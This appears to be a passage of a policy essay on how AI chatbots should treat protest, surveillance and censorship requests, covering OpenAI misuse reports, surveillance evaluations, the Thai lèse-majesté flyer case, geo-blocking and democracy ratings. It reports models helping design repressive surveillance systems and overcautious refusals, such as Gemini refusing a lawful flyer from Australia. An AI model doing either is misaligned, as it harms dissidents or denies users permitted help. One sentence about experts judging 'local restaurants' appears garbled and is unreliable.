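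Companies also share information without receiving a demand. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the relevant authorities information about two covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI concluded that the Russian users were operating from Russia even though they had connected through VPNs. A VPN therefore may not make a protester anonymous to the chatbot's provider.

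The easiest way for the police to read a user's chats may be through the phone itself, since anyone who can unlock it can probably open the chat history. A domestic chatbot may expose its users even more. The Russian storage law examined in Podchasov applies to anyone who runs a system for "receiving, transmitting, delivering and/or processing" electronic communications. The law was written for messaging services, but its wording looks broad enough to include a chatbot.

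A model that gives security advice should mention, once and briefly, that the conversation may be stored. Asking where a route ends or who will use a server helps the model tell safe requests from dangerous ones, but the answers become part of the record. The model should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does, and it rarely needs names. An open model running on the user's own computer sends nothing to a provider, although the police can still seize the computer.

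### When the authorities ask for help

People who monitor protesters use chatbots too. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that the company banned. The users asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would scan posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. One of the tool's stated purposes was to find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT translate screenshots announcing Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, and proofread claims that their findings had gone to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

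OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool and saw no sign that it ran on OpenAI's models. One user had ChatGPT debug code that appeared to run the tool, and that code mostly referred to a version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. The ban therefore removed a source of programming help but could not stop the tool from running.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar cases from later that year. One user wanted a project plan for a social media "probe" to scan for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people traveled. A third asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia, and ChatGPT returned only public information that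 did not identify the organizers. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that users of another set of banned accounts had sought help designing monitoring systems.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the best evidence of what a refusal achieves. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The same user described a much larger effort to silence dissidents, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running locally. An organization with those resources can work around a refusal far more easily than a first-time protest organizer can.

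These reports cover only what OpenAI detected and chose to publish, so they can't show how common such uses are or whether other governments do the same. They do show why a company needs to look at accounts as well as individual requests. Debugging code or translating a poster is ordinary work, and its purpose may become clear only from weeks of conversations.

### How readily models help with surveillance

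*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested whether models resist requests that would help someone gain undue power over others. Its 138 scenarios include surveillance and repression, but also disinformation and abuses by companies. Other language models scored each response, which passed if the tested model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request.

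In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a system that would disrupt protests and use facial recognition to identify their organizers, while DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorized protests. All five models did poorly at recognizing the purpose of software they were asked to maintain, even when the code made it obvious.

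Hussain's study of ChatGPT, published in October 2026, seems to contradict the good result for OpenAI's model. ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. It helped with six of the seven about infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring with little human review. It described an automated system that would watch journalists and activists and recommend follow-up action against each one. In one reply, it declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a government would use cameras, phone records and social media to do it.

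The two results are compatible because the requests were different. Hall's direct requests made the authoritarian purpose explicit, while many of Hussain's read like ordinary engineering tasks. A city might want a camera plan to investigate robberies, and a trucking company might monitor its drivers for fatigue. The models may also have differed, since Hussain used whichever model ChatGPT's website gave logged-out visitors, and OpenAI did not disclose the version. One person judged the responses, and Hussain says the requests were not a representative sample. So Hussain's study shows that ChatGPT often helped with surveillance tasks, some of them plainly repressive, but not that it would help with 60% of all such requests.

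Hall also gives the case against refusing. A government official who wants to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be improving public services or building a tool of repression, and the model may not be able to tell which. If it refused every request that could be misused, it would be useless for most legitimate government work. On this view, voters and courts should control officials, and private companies should not overrule an elected government. That argument is much weaker in the restrictive capital, where voters can't remove the government and the courts uphold every ban.

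### Refusing organizers while helping those who watch them

A model that reacts to the wording of requests could easily end up turning away protesters and helping the police. An organizer's request tends to contain words like "protest", "police" and "banned", which sound risky, whereas a request for software that matches faces across 500 cameras can sound like routine engineering.

Some evidence suggests this imbalance exists. Pattison and colleagues found high refusal rates for requests to get around unjust rules. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models refused requests to mobilize people more often than requests to express opinions, even when the mobilization was peaceful and supported the government. The imbalance is likely but unproven, because neither team asked the same models to help with surveillance.

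Such a model would favor a government over its critics, adding to the advantage the government already has in staff, cameras and legal powers. Well-funded security services probably gain little from a chatbot, as the Takaichi case suggests, but Hussain argues that a state with limited technical capacity could gain a meaningful advantage. A small police force that couldn't previously identify people in a crowd might learn how from the model, while the model refuses to tell those people how to stay anonymous.

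Refusing all police requests would also be a mistake. Officers in the permissive capital may want to estimate the size of the march to redirect traffic and keep exits clear. This requires counting people without identifying them, and it helps the state meet its duty to facilitate assemblies. A model can help with this, and it can also help researchers who study protests collect large numbers of public posts.

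The two Strasbourg judgments suggest three questions about a request that would identify individuals: whether there is a specific suspicion against them, what law authorizes the search, and who checks that the authorities follow it. Finding the person who stabbed someone at the march could meet those conditions, but naming all 400 marchers would not. The model should refuse to help name them even if the request mentions only image files and a matching threshold.

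A developer could test for an imbalance with a pair of requests, one asking how marchers can stay out of a facial recognition database and the other asking how to build that database from photographs of the march. The test should include versions with and without political vocabulary. If the model builds the database but won't explain how to stay out of it, making it more cautious in general could worsen the imbalance, because the marchers' request is the one that sounds dangerous.

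## Whose law a model should follow

Most of the answers so far use human rights law to decide what a model should help with. A developer could instead follow the law where the user is, follow the law of its own country, or judge each request by its likely results. These standards often lead to the same decision, so comparing them requires a case where they lead to different ones.

Suppose a user in Brisbane wants a flyer for a demonstration outside the Thai consulate, arguing that King Vajiralongkorn costs taxpayers too much and should give up personal control of the crown's fortune. A user in Bangkok then asks for the same flyer with a local meeting place. In Australia this is ordinary political speech. Thailand's lèse-majesté law, Section 112 of its criminal code, makes insulting the monarch a crime punishable by three to fifteen years in prison for each offense, and courts have applied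 it to fairly mild criticism.

### Local law

The case for deferring to local law combines a claim about governments' rights with some practical worries:

1. A state has the right to make law for the people in its territory.
2. Where those people chose their lawmakers, a foreign company should not override their choice.
3. Breaking the law can put the company's staff and users in prison.
4. A company that breaks the law can lose the market, and then everyone in the country loses the model.
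5. A model should therefore refuse what the law forbids where the user is or where the activity would take place.

Sovereignty gives a state less control over a foreign developer than over its own residents. Simmons's *Political Obligation and Authority* distinguishes the rights states claim over people within their jurisdiction from those they claim against outsiders. Residents are supposed to obey, while outsiders are only supposed to avoid interfering with the state's governing or taking over its functions. An American company with no business in Thailand is an outsider, and it doesn't take over any function of the Thai government by writing a flyer for someone.

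A company that opens a Bangkok office is in a different position, because it chose to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's objection to the idea that people agree to obey the law simply by staying in the country where they were born. Hume compared them to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A company decides to enter a country with advice from lawyers, so the argument from consent works better for it than for most citizens. But *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism* holds that other reasons can defeat a voluntary obligation, as when the obligation is to an unjust regime.

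Democratic choice is a strong reason to follow a law like Australia's age limit for social media. An elected parliament passed it, courts can review it, and a developer that dislikes it can campaign openly for its repeal. Democratic choice is a much weaker reason to follow a law against criticizing those in power, because such a law restricts the debate that voters need in order to change it. In Thailand, the Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election after promising to amend section 112. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that the promise amounted to an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and later dissolved the party. Most voters had backed other parties, so the election doesn't prove that Thais want the law changed, but since the ruling no party can safely campaign to change it.

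The danger to staff is the best reason for a company to comply. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Moscow. Employees shouldn't have to go to prison for what a chatbot writes. But this reason applies only where the government can reach the company's staff, and it doesn't extend to users in the same way, because the police can arrest a user for handing out a flyer whoever wrote it. A warning about that risk helps users decide whether to take it. If the model refuses, they may write the flyer themselves without having been warned.

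A company whose model doesn't follow a country's law could also lose that market. Thailand blocked all of YouTube for nearly five months in 2007 over clips mocking the previous king, so Thais lost everything else on the site as well. The risk of a block is a reason to comply, but it could be used to justify any concession. A chatbot that won't criticize the king is still worth having if it explains contracts and homework, but not if it reports its users to the police.

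These considerations can justify a company in restricting some answers inside Thailand, but they give it no reason to restrict its answers to the user in Brisbane. They also don't show that anyone has a moral duty to obey section 112.

### The duty to obey an unjust government

Philosophers who ask whether people have a duty to obey the law mean a duty to obey it because it is the law, which Simmons calls a "content-independent" duty. People should refrain from murder whether or not a statute forbids it, so murder cannot be used to test for a duty to obey. The flyer is a better test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* points out that law often forbids morally innocent behavior, and that a duty to obey is then the only moral reason to comply.

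John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, and that people in a just or nearly just society must therefore generally obey its laws. He included some unjust laws, as long as the injustice stays within limits and doesn't keep falling on the same people. By this reasoning, an organizer in the permissive capital who finds the notice rule pointless should still notify the police. But the duty depends on the institutions being nearly just, so it doesn't require the organizer in the restrictive capital to apply for a permit that critics never get.

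Simmons (2019), himself a skeptic, describes in *Obligation, political* the skeptics' position that most citizens have no general duty to obey the law, however just their government. On this view, people still have ordinary moral reasons not to hurt or cheat one another, but someone who wants a model to refuse a request has to show what is wrong with it beyond its being illegal.

Simmons also rejects attempts to base a government's authority on its subjects' loyalty, because a state could then gain authority by indoctrinating them. That matters for Thailand, where defenders of section 112 often cite the public's reverence for the king. The reverence may be sincere, but its extent is hard to measure when insulting the king is a crime.

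Simmons treats a government's legitimacy and the duty to obey it together, but Allen Buchanan separates them in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). Buchanan considers a government legitimate if it is morally justified in exercising political power. To qualify, it must do a credible job of protecting basic human rights, by means that respect those rights, and it must be democratic where democracy is achievable. On this account, a developer has reason not to obstruct a legitimate government but may have no duty to do what it wants.

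Buchanan's test applies to a whole government, but a model has to respond to one law at a time. A legitimate government can pass an indefensible law, and laws against assault are good even under an illegitimate one. Rawls and Buchanan can tell a developer how much benefit of the doubt a government deserves, but the developer still has to evaluate each law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that none of these theories has won general agreement, but it distinguishes legal obligation from moral obligation. A statement that people have a legal obligation describes the law, and it can be true even under a tyrant whom nobody has a moral duty to obey. A model can therefore tell the Bangkok user exactly what section 112 forbids without implying that they ought to comply.

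### The law of the developer's home country

A developer tired of comparing foreign legal systems might prefer to rely on the one it already has to follow:

1. A company must obey its home country's law wherever its users are.
2. Its home government has a better claim to its obedience than a foreign government does.
3. Following one country's law gives all its users the same answer.
4. A model should therefore help with whatever its developer's home law allows.

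A company must obey its home law, but that law rarely determines whether its model should help with a request. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the American government from banning a protest flyer, but it doesn't require an American company to write one, and it probably protects a company that declines. Home law decides the question only when it prohibits the help, as sanctions can.

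The home government has a better claim to authority over the company than over its users abroad. Users in Bangkok and Brisbane never voted for the US Congress, so its laws have no more democratic authority over them than Thai law has over a user in Ohio. Following home law everywhere would also give each company's users the same answer, but users of companies from different countries would get different ones. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required chatbots offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Those rules don't cover services abroad, but a Chinese developer that treated home law as its standard everywhere would apply them to a student in Brisbane. People who favor this standard usually seem to have American law in mind, and they probably want strong protection for speech. They would do better to argue for that directly, especially since a home government can weaken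 its own protections.

A company's home law partly protects it from foreign penalties. American courts don't enforce other countries' criminal punishments, and a 2010 statute stops them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech standards. In practice, a Thai court can usually punish an American company only through its staff, money or service in Thailand.

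### Human rights law

The argument for using human rights law starts from what companies owe to people rather than to governments:

1. Companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government doesn't.
2. Those rights include expression, peaceful assembly and privacy, which a law may limit only if it passes the three-part test.
3. A model that refuses because of a law that fails the test helps that law restrict people's rights.
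4. A company can tell, at least in clear cases, which laws fail.
5. A model should therefore help with what human rights law protects, even where local law forbids it, as far as the company is able.

The first claim comes from the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They say that every business is expected to respect human rights, whatever the local government is willing to do. Principle 23 tells companies to comply with all applicable laws and, when local law conflicts with human rights, to "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". The commentary adds that a company that can't fully respect those rights should respect them as far as circumstances allow and be able to show how it tried.

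The Principles ask companies to comply with the law and respect human rights, but don't tell them to break the law when they can't do both. Companies have to work out for themselves what to do then. BIICL, a British institute for international law, lists several options: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country.

Principle 19 distinguishes harm that a company causes or contributes to from harm linked to it only through a business partner. If a developer trains its model to refuse criticism of the Thai king, the developer's own product causes any harm, and the developer should stop. If a Thai ministry builds a public chatbot on the model and sets it to collect the names of critics, and the developer had no part in that, the developer should use its leverage, such as a threat to cut off access. If it has no leverage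 and can't gain any, it should consider ending the contract, after weighing whether that would leave people worse off. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the developer should expect to see a change.

When a model writes flyers about every leader except those who jail their critics, its refusals extend the effect of the law used against those critics. Under the United Nations commentary, a company can be responsible for omissions as well as actions. A skeptic could object that refusing to write a flyer restricts nobody's rights, since nobody has a right to a chatbot's labor and users can write the flyer themselves. That objection is fair for a company that declines all political work, but less convincing when the model refuses only for these leaders. Still, a refusal is a much smaller wrong than giving the police a user's chats.

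#### What to do when a government makes a demand

In 2004 Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence. The scandal was one reason the Global Network Initiative was founded in 2008. This coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics has included Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

A Thai official might telephone a company that belongs to the Global Network Initiative and ask it to stop its chatbot from criticizing the king. Under the Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, the company would ask for a written order that gives the legal basis and the responsible official's name, and would insist that the government follow its own legal procedure. It would read the order narrowly, so an order about insults to the king needn't stop the chatbot from explaining section 112 or the history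 of the monarchy. It would also interpret the official's jurisdiction narrowly and apply the restriction only to users in Thailand. If the order still looked too broad or contrary to human rights standards, the company could ask for changes or go to a Thai court. It would also tell users what it had blocked, why and on whose authority.

Under the Global Network Initiative's guidelines, a company doesn't have to fight every order. It can choose cases by their importance, cost and chance of success, and it should protect the safety and liberty of its staff. Independent assessors check each member every two years, but the individual assessments are confidential, so the public can't verify much of this. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the Initiative declines to say which countries its members should enter or leave, and concedes that following its principles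 may lead a government to block a company's service.

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies the same rules to AI services. These rules work best when there is an order to examine. They help less when a restriction enters a model through state-controlled media in its training text, because there is no official request for the company to challenge.

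#### Objections to the human rights standard

The ICCPR binds only states, so no court could hold a developer in breach of it. The United Nations commentary accepts this and leaves legal liability largely to national law. But a developer needs a defensible standard for its policy, and that standard doesn't have to be legally enforceable against it.

China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia is not a party. A developer therefore can't tell either government that it is breaking a treaty promise, as it can tell Thailand, which joined in 1996. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility doesn't depend on what the state has agreed to. Justifying that standard requires the moral claim that people in Saudi Arabia have these rights whether or not their government accepts them. Anyone who rejects that claim will see the standard as foreign values imposed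 on the country. However, Saudis can't remove their government, so its position isn't a reliable guide to what they would accept.

Vagueness is a more practical problem, because experts applying similar tests can disagree. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld an Austrian woman's €480 fine for disparaging the Prophet Muhammad, although the UN Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the ICCPR in most circumstances. A developer will face similar cases, but Section 112 isn't one of them, since the Committee says that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism and has singled out lèse-majesté laws as a concern. Local law can be just as vague, as with the backsliding capital's rule about public order. The standard is also specific enough for research, since The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* used it to assess laws in six jurisdictions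 and the practices of eight AI providers.

The most serious objection is that private firms would be judging states. Voters didn't elect a developer's policy team and can't remove it. A company that overrides legislatures whenever it disagrees with them would be claiming a power it shouldn't have. But a company that defers to every law is also making a judgment, because it has decided that section 112 deserves its help. A developer can limit its discretion by relying on published interpretations from UN bodies, overriding local law only in clear cases, and following the rulings of independent courts. Its power is also smaller than the objection implies, because a model that writes the flyer doesn't repeal section 112 or stop the police from enforcing it.

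### A direct judgment of consequences

A developer could also set all law aside and have the model consider only what would happen:

1. What matters about an answer is its effect on everyone it reaches.
2. Laws and treaties matter only through their effects, such as the risk of prison.
3. A model can estimate these effects well enough to act on them.
4. A model should therefore help whenever the likely good outweighs the likely harm, whatever any law says.

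Nearly everyone agrees that effects matter, but fewer people think that only effects matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who could do more good by giving money to charity than by repaying a debt. If only effects count, the creditor seems to have no claim to the money. In the same way, a user could lose the right to criticize a king whenever the criticism seemed likely to achieve little.

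The larger problem is that the estimate is hard to make. For the Bangkok flyer, the model would have to estimate the chance of an arrest, the number of people who might be caught with copies, and the value of one small demonstration to Thai politics. Even decades later, historians might not agree on the demonstration's value. A model also answers the same request for many people, so it would repeat any mistake. Users also couldn't predict what it would do.

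This standard also gives governments a bad incentive. A longer prison sentence makes writing the flyer look more harmful, so a government could make models refuse more often by increasing the penalty.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by judging the consequences of general rules instead of individual answers. It might find, for example, that helping with peaceful criticism and warning about the penalties works better over thousands of conversations than guessing the consequences each time. That rule would be close to the human rights standard. The developer would still have to weigh consequences when deciding which dangers call for a warning and which call for a refusal.

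### Blocking content in one country only

Search and social media companies have faced the same conflict for more than 20 years. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it couldn't reliably tell where its users were, but experts estimated it could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, so the French ruling also changed what Americans could buy.

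Companies later learned to restrict content in only one country, a practice called geo-blocking. To end the 2007 ban on YouTube, Google agreed to block clips that broke Thailand's lèse-majesté law, but only for users in Thailand. In August 2020 Facebook blocked users in Thailand from Royalist Marketplace, a group with more than a million members that discussed the monarchy. Its founder, an exiled academic in Japan, could still open it. Facebook said it was preparing to challenge the Thai government's demand in court. The founder started a replacement group, which attracted hundreds of thousands of members within days.

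Google took a different approach in China. From 2006 to 2010 it ran a separate censored search engine that told users when it had removed results, so they at least knew that something was missing.

Courts disagree about whether a search engine must remove results outside the court's jurisdiction. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from search results worldwide. Two years later, the European Union's highest court held that EU law did not require Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" outside the EU.

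The Oversight Board regards geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to comply with a bad law, because the content stays available elsewhere. It works well for a video, which already exists and has its own address. A company can block that address in Thailand, tell viewers why, and unblock it if the law changes.

A chatbot writes a flyer only when someone asks for it, so the flyer can't be put on a list in advance. If the developer instead trains the model to avoid criticizing the king, the restriction applies wherever the model is used, including in an Australian newspaper's research tool. The newspaper may never find out, and the Oversight Board warns that even if it did, the newspaper could have trouble overriding the restriction. The training may also affect answers the developer didn't intend to restrict, such as those about the palace budget or Thailand's 1932 revolution.

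The alternative is to leave the general model unchanged and add restrictions for one country. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, describes two ways of doing this in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI was working with the technology company G42 on a separate version for the Emirati government. This version would be an existing model with further training, and it might have content restrictions. Everyone else in the country would keep the global ChatGPT, which would withhold what Emirati law prohibits and notify users when it did. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to stating in each affected response what type of information was left out and why.

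A country filter still has to judge text that nobody has seen before, so it will block some harmless answers and miss some forbidden ones. It also has to identify the user's country, which a VPN can disguise. If a Thai startup sends its customers' questions through a server in Singapore, the developer may see only that they came from Singapore. Albergotti adds that users can sometimes word prompts to get around a model's restrictions, or switch to an open model that runs on their own device. A government may therefore decide that a country filter lets too much through and press for changes to the model itself. Developers have the most reason to resist this demand, because the changes would also restrict people in other countries.

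### The same flyer in Brisbane and Bangkok

For an American developer, the four standards give these answers.

| Standard | User in Brisbane | User in Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| Local law | Help | Refuse |
| Home-country law | Help | Help |
| Human rights law | Help | Help and warn about section 112; if a binding order requires a block, apply it only in Thailand and tell the user |
| Consequences | Help | Depends on the risk, what the user understands and what the flyer might achieve |

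All four standards support helping the user in Brisbane. But when the Oversight Board sent a similar request from an Australian internet address, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused at least once and cited lèse-majesté laws. None of the standards justifies that refusal, whatever its real cause.

Thailand might disagree, because its criminal code extends section 112 to acts committed abroad. In 2011 Thai police arrested Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, while he was visiting the country. He had translated parts of a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado, and he spent more than a year in prison before receiving a royal pardon. If every country's speech laws applied worldwide, nobody could legally criticize a ruler who had banned criticism, so a developer should not have the model refuse on this basis. The model should mention the risk, though, because the Brisbane user may have family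 in Thailand or a flight to Bangkok booked.

The user in Bangkok is a much harder case. One can argue for refusal because the penalty is severe, friends who hand out copies would share the risk, and the model can't be sure the user understands the danger. A developer with a Thai office also has to consider its employees there. On the other side, the flyer is peaceful criticism of a head of state, which human rights law strongly protects, and an adult in Bangkok is probably better able to judge the danger than a company in California. Thai protesters openly demanded reform of the monarchy in 2020, and many of them understood the risks.

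Helping seems the better default where no binding order applies, provided the model explains the penalty and asks whether the user wants to go ahead before it writes anything. It could also suggest leaving the king out and writing only about changing section 112, which may be less dangerous but is not safe. If a valid order requires the company to block the flyer, the model should say that Thai law is the reason, so the user doesn't mistake the block for a judgment that the flyer is wrong.

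If the user in Bangkok is using a VPN, the model may not be able to tell the two users apart, so it can include a sentence about section 112 whenever someone asks for this flyer. That sentence could keep the Bangkok user out of prison, and the Brisbane user would need only a few seconds to read it.

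## How the kind of government changes the harm judgment

The users in Brisbane and Bangkok want the same flyer, but the one in Bangkok runs a much greater risk of prison for it. Repression makes a model's help more valuable, because people have few other places to get it, but also more dangerous, because the police punish those who use it.

Iran is an extreme example of both effects. In January 2026, protests over the economy spread from Tehran across the country, and people organized them partly through social media. In *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson (2026) reports that the authorities killed thousands of people, imprisoned around 50,000 and cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days. Some of the prisoners had only posted critical comments or messages supporting the protesters. Vesteinsson calls technology for getting around censorship a "lifeline" in such places,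 but also reports that a man accused of having a Starlink satellite terminal died as a result of his violent arrest.

Both effects tend to peak at the same time. Freedom House observes that campaigns of arrests for critical speech often coincide with mass protests, when the most people want help organizing.

### A simple model

A short formula helps to keep the two effects apart:

value of helping = u[pB − (1 − p)H] − p·r·D

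- p is the share of people making the request who are peaceful.
- B is the benefit when a peaceful person achieves what they asked about.
- H is the harm when one of the others does.
- u is uplift, here the fraction of that benefit or harm that the model's help adds.
- r is how much the help changes a peaceful user's chance of getting caught.
- D is the harm to that user if the police do catch them.

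In an invented example, 98% of the people who ask for a march plan are peaceful, B is 1, H is 10, u is 0.2, and getting caught is 50 times as bad as a successful march is good (D = 50). The first part of the formula is 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.2), or about 0.16. If the help raises the user's chance of arrest by 2 in 1,000, the second part is about 0.10 and the total is about 0.06, which favors helping. If it raises the chance by 4 in 1,000, the second part doubles and the total falls to about −0.04.

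| Invented case (p = 0.98, H = 10, u = 0.2) | B | r | D | Value of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive capital, where the penalty is a small fine | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Restrictive capital, small added risk | 1 | 0.002 | 50 | +0.06 |
| Restrictive capital, larger added risk | 1 | 0.004 | 50 | −0.04 |
| The same, but the march matters twice as much | 2 | 0.004 | 50 | +0.16 |
| The same as the third case, but a warning makes the user safer | 1 | −0.002 | 50 | +0.25 |

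In the restrictive capital with B at 1, the answer changes from help to refuse when the added risk reaches about 3 in 1,000. Nobody can measure the risk to one organizer that precisely, so the formula can't decide individual requests. It is more useful for showing which facts matter.

The most important of these is r, the danger that helping adds compared with refusing. Someone who will march whatever the model does already faces most of the danger, so a plan adds little. Advice to keep names off the flyer and leave the phone at home could make r negative by reducing that danger. For someone who would have stayed at home without the plan, r is the whole risk of arrest at the march.

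The formula also leaves out the people the organizer recruits. Suppose the flyer brings out ten people who would otherwise have stayed home, and each runs a risk of 2 in 1,000. The expected harm to them is 10 × 0.002 × 50 = 1, about six times the gain in the first part of the formula. A fuller calculation would also count what those ten people achieve by marching. Even so, the danger grows with collective-action potential, and explaining a VPN to one student puts far fewer people at risk than advertising a banned march.

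### Refusing for the user's own safety

A developer could accept that the march is peaceful and that the ban on it is unjust, and still want its model to refuse:

1. In a restrictive jurisdiction, people who take part in this activity can face prison, injury or death.
2. The model's help makes it more likely that the user will take part or get caught.
3. That harm is much greater than anything one flyer or march is likely to achieve.
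4. The user may not understand the danger.
5. A user who gets no help will probably be safer.
6. A developer that cares about its users should therefore have the model refuse.

The Oversight Board found that models often mention risk when they advise against protesting repressive governments, and the risk is real. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that violence against protesters around Tanzania's 2025 election caused at least 1,000 deaths. But danger isn't limited to repressive governments. A Freedom House survey, covered in Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, found arrests or imprisonment for online expression in at least 57 of 72 countries. In the United States, police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. If the possibility of arrest were enough to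 justify refusal, models would have to refuse political requests almost everywhere, so the case for refusal has to depend on how likely and severe the harm is.

Saying that the harm outweighs the benefit partly means judging how much someone's political commitments are worth to them. Adults may take serious risks for things they value, such as reporting from wars or climbing mountains, and most people don't think a shop should refuse to sell rope to climbers. If a developer gave half weight to harms that an informed user had accepted, the third case in the table would move from −0.04 back to +0.06.

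People can consent only to risks they know about, which is a reason for the model to explain the danger before it helps. Even after that explanation, a 15-year-old can't consent to the risk of years in prison in the way an adult can, and an organizer can't consent for the people who read the flyer. This second problem is most serious with exiles, because someone in Berlin who calls a march in the restrictive capital may be in little danger, while everyone who turns up could go to prison. The flyer should therefore say that the police have banned the march, so that readers can decide for themselves whether to go.

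Users also often have better information about the danger than the model does. An organizer in the restrictive capital may know that the police ignore small gatherings on weekdays, or that they arrest marshals but not marchers. The model might have only a general, possibly outdated description of the law. But a first-time organizer may not know what a phone or a photo file reveals, which the model can explain. The user and the model can combine their information only if the model engages with the request.

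It is also doubtful that refusing makes users safer. Some will give up, and a few of those will avoid prison because of it. Others will ask a stranger in a group chat, copy a plan from a country with milder police, or install the first free VPN they find. Better alternatives have become scarcer. Freedom House, which lost funding itself, reports that in 2025 the US government stopped funding developers of anti-censorship and encrypted communication tools, as well as groups that helped activists under threat.

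Defenders of refusal can reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If police arrest someone because of a flyer the model wrote, the developer contributed to the arrest. If the model refuses and the user follows bad advice from elsewhere, the developer did not write that advice. This is the hardest objection to answer, and the formula leaves it out because it counts both kinds of harm equally. But the police and the government are responsible for jailing a peaceful marcher, and the marcher chose to take the risk. The developer still has a duty to avoid careless help, such as a flyer that includes an organizer's name and phone number with no mention of the risk. That duty supports warnings and careful drafting more than it supports refusing peaceful adults.

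### How researchers rate governments

A developer that wants its model to treat countries differently needs some way to tell them apart, and published ratings are the obvious source.

Freedom House, a nonprofit that promotes democracy, publishes *Freedom in the World* every year. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country, such as whether its elections were fair, and award up to four points for each answer. A formula converts the points into one of three statuses: Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The 2026 edition involved 134 analysts, who defended their proposed scores at review meetings. They start from the previous year's score and usually change it only when something specific has happened, such as a crackdown on the media. Freedom House also publishes *Freedom on the Net*, which scores internet freedom out of 100, with 70 or more counted as Free and less than 40 as Not Free.

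*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four groups: liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies (whose elections fall well short of free and fair) and closed autocracies. It uses data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. The report also estimates how uncertain the sorting is. It puts 21 countries, including Kenya, in a "grey zone" because they are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side.

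Both organizations depend on expert opinion, and critics question how far it can be trusted. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Little and Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. They considered expert bias as one possible reason the expert ratings differed from these indicators.

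Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested one form of this bias on 334 V-Dem experts. About half were asked to assess global democracy before their own country's, to see whether thinking about the world made them more pessimistic about home. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), these experts rated their own country's democracy 0.31 on average, while the others rated theirs 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. Assessing global democracy first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. V-Dem published the study and only about a fifth of its experts took part, but the result is some evidence that global pessimism doesn't drive the country ratings.

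*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses easily observed facts to predict the existing ratings and finds that democracy has declined, but later and less than some of the ratings suggest. Uncertainty about the ratings gives a developer little reason to doubt that Norway is freer than Saudi Arabia. It matters most for countries near a dividing line between categories, where a small bias could change the category and, under some policies, the model's answer.

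### Where ratings mislead a model

Ratings always lag behind events. *Freedom in the World 2026* appeared in March 2026 but covers only 2025, so by December its newest information was eleven months old. A model that relies on ratings from its training data instead of looking up the current ones could be further behind.

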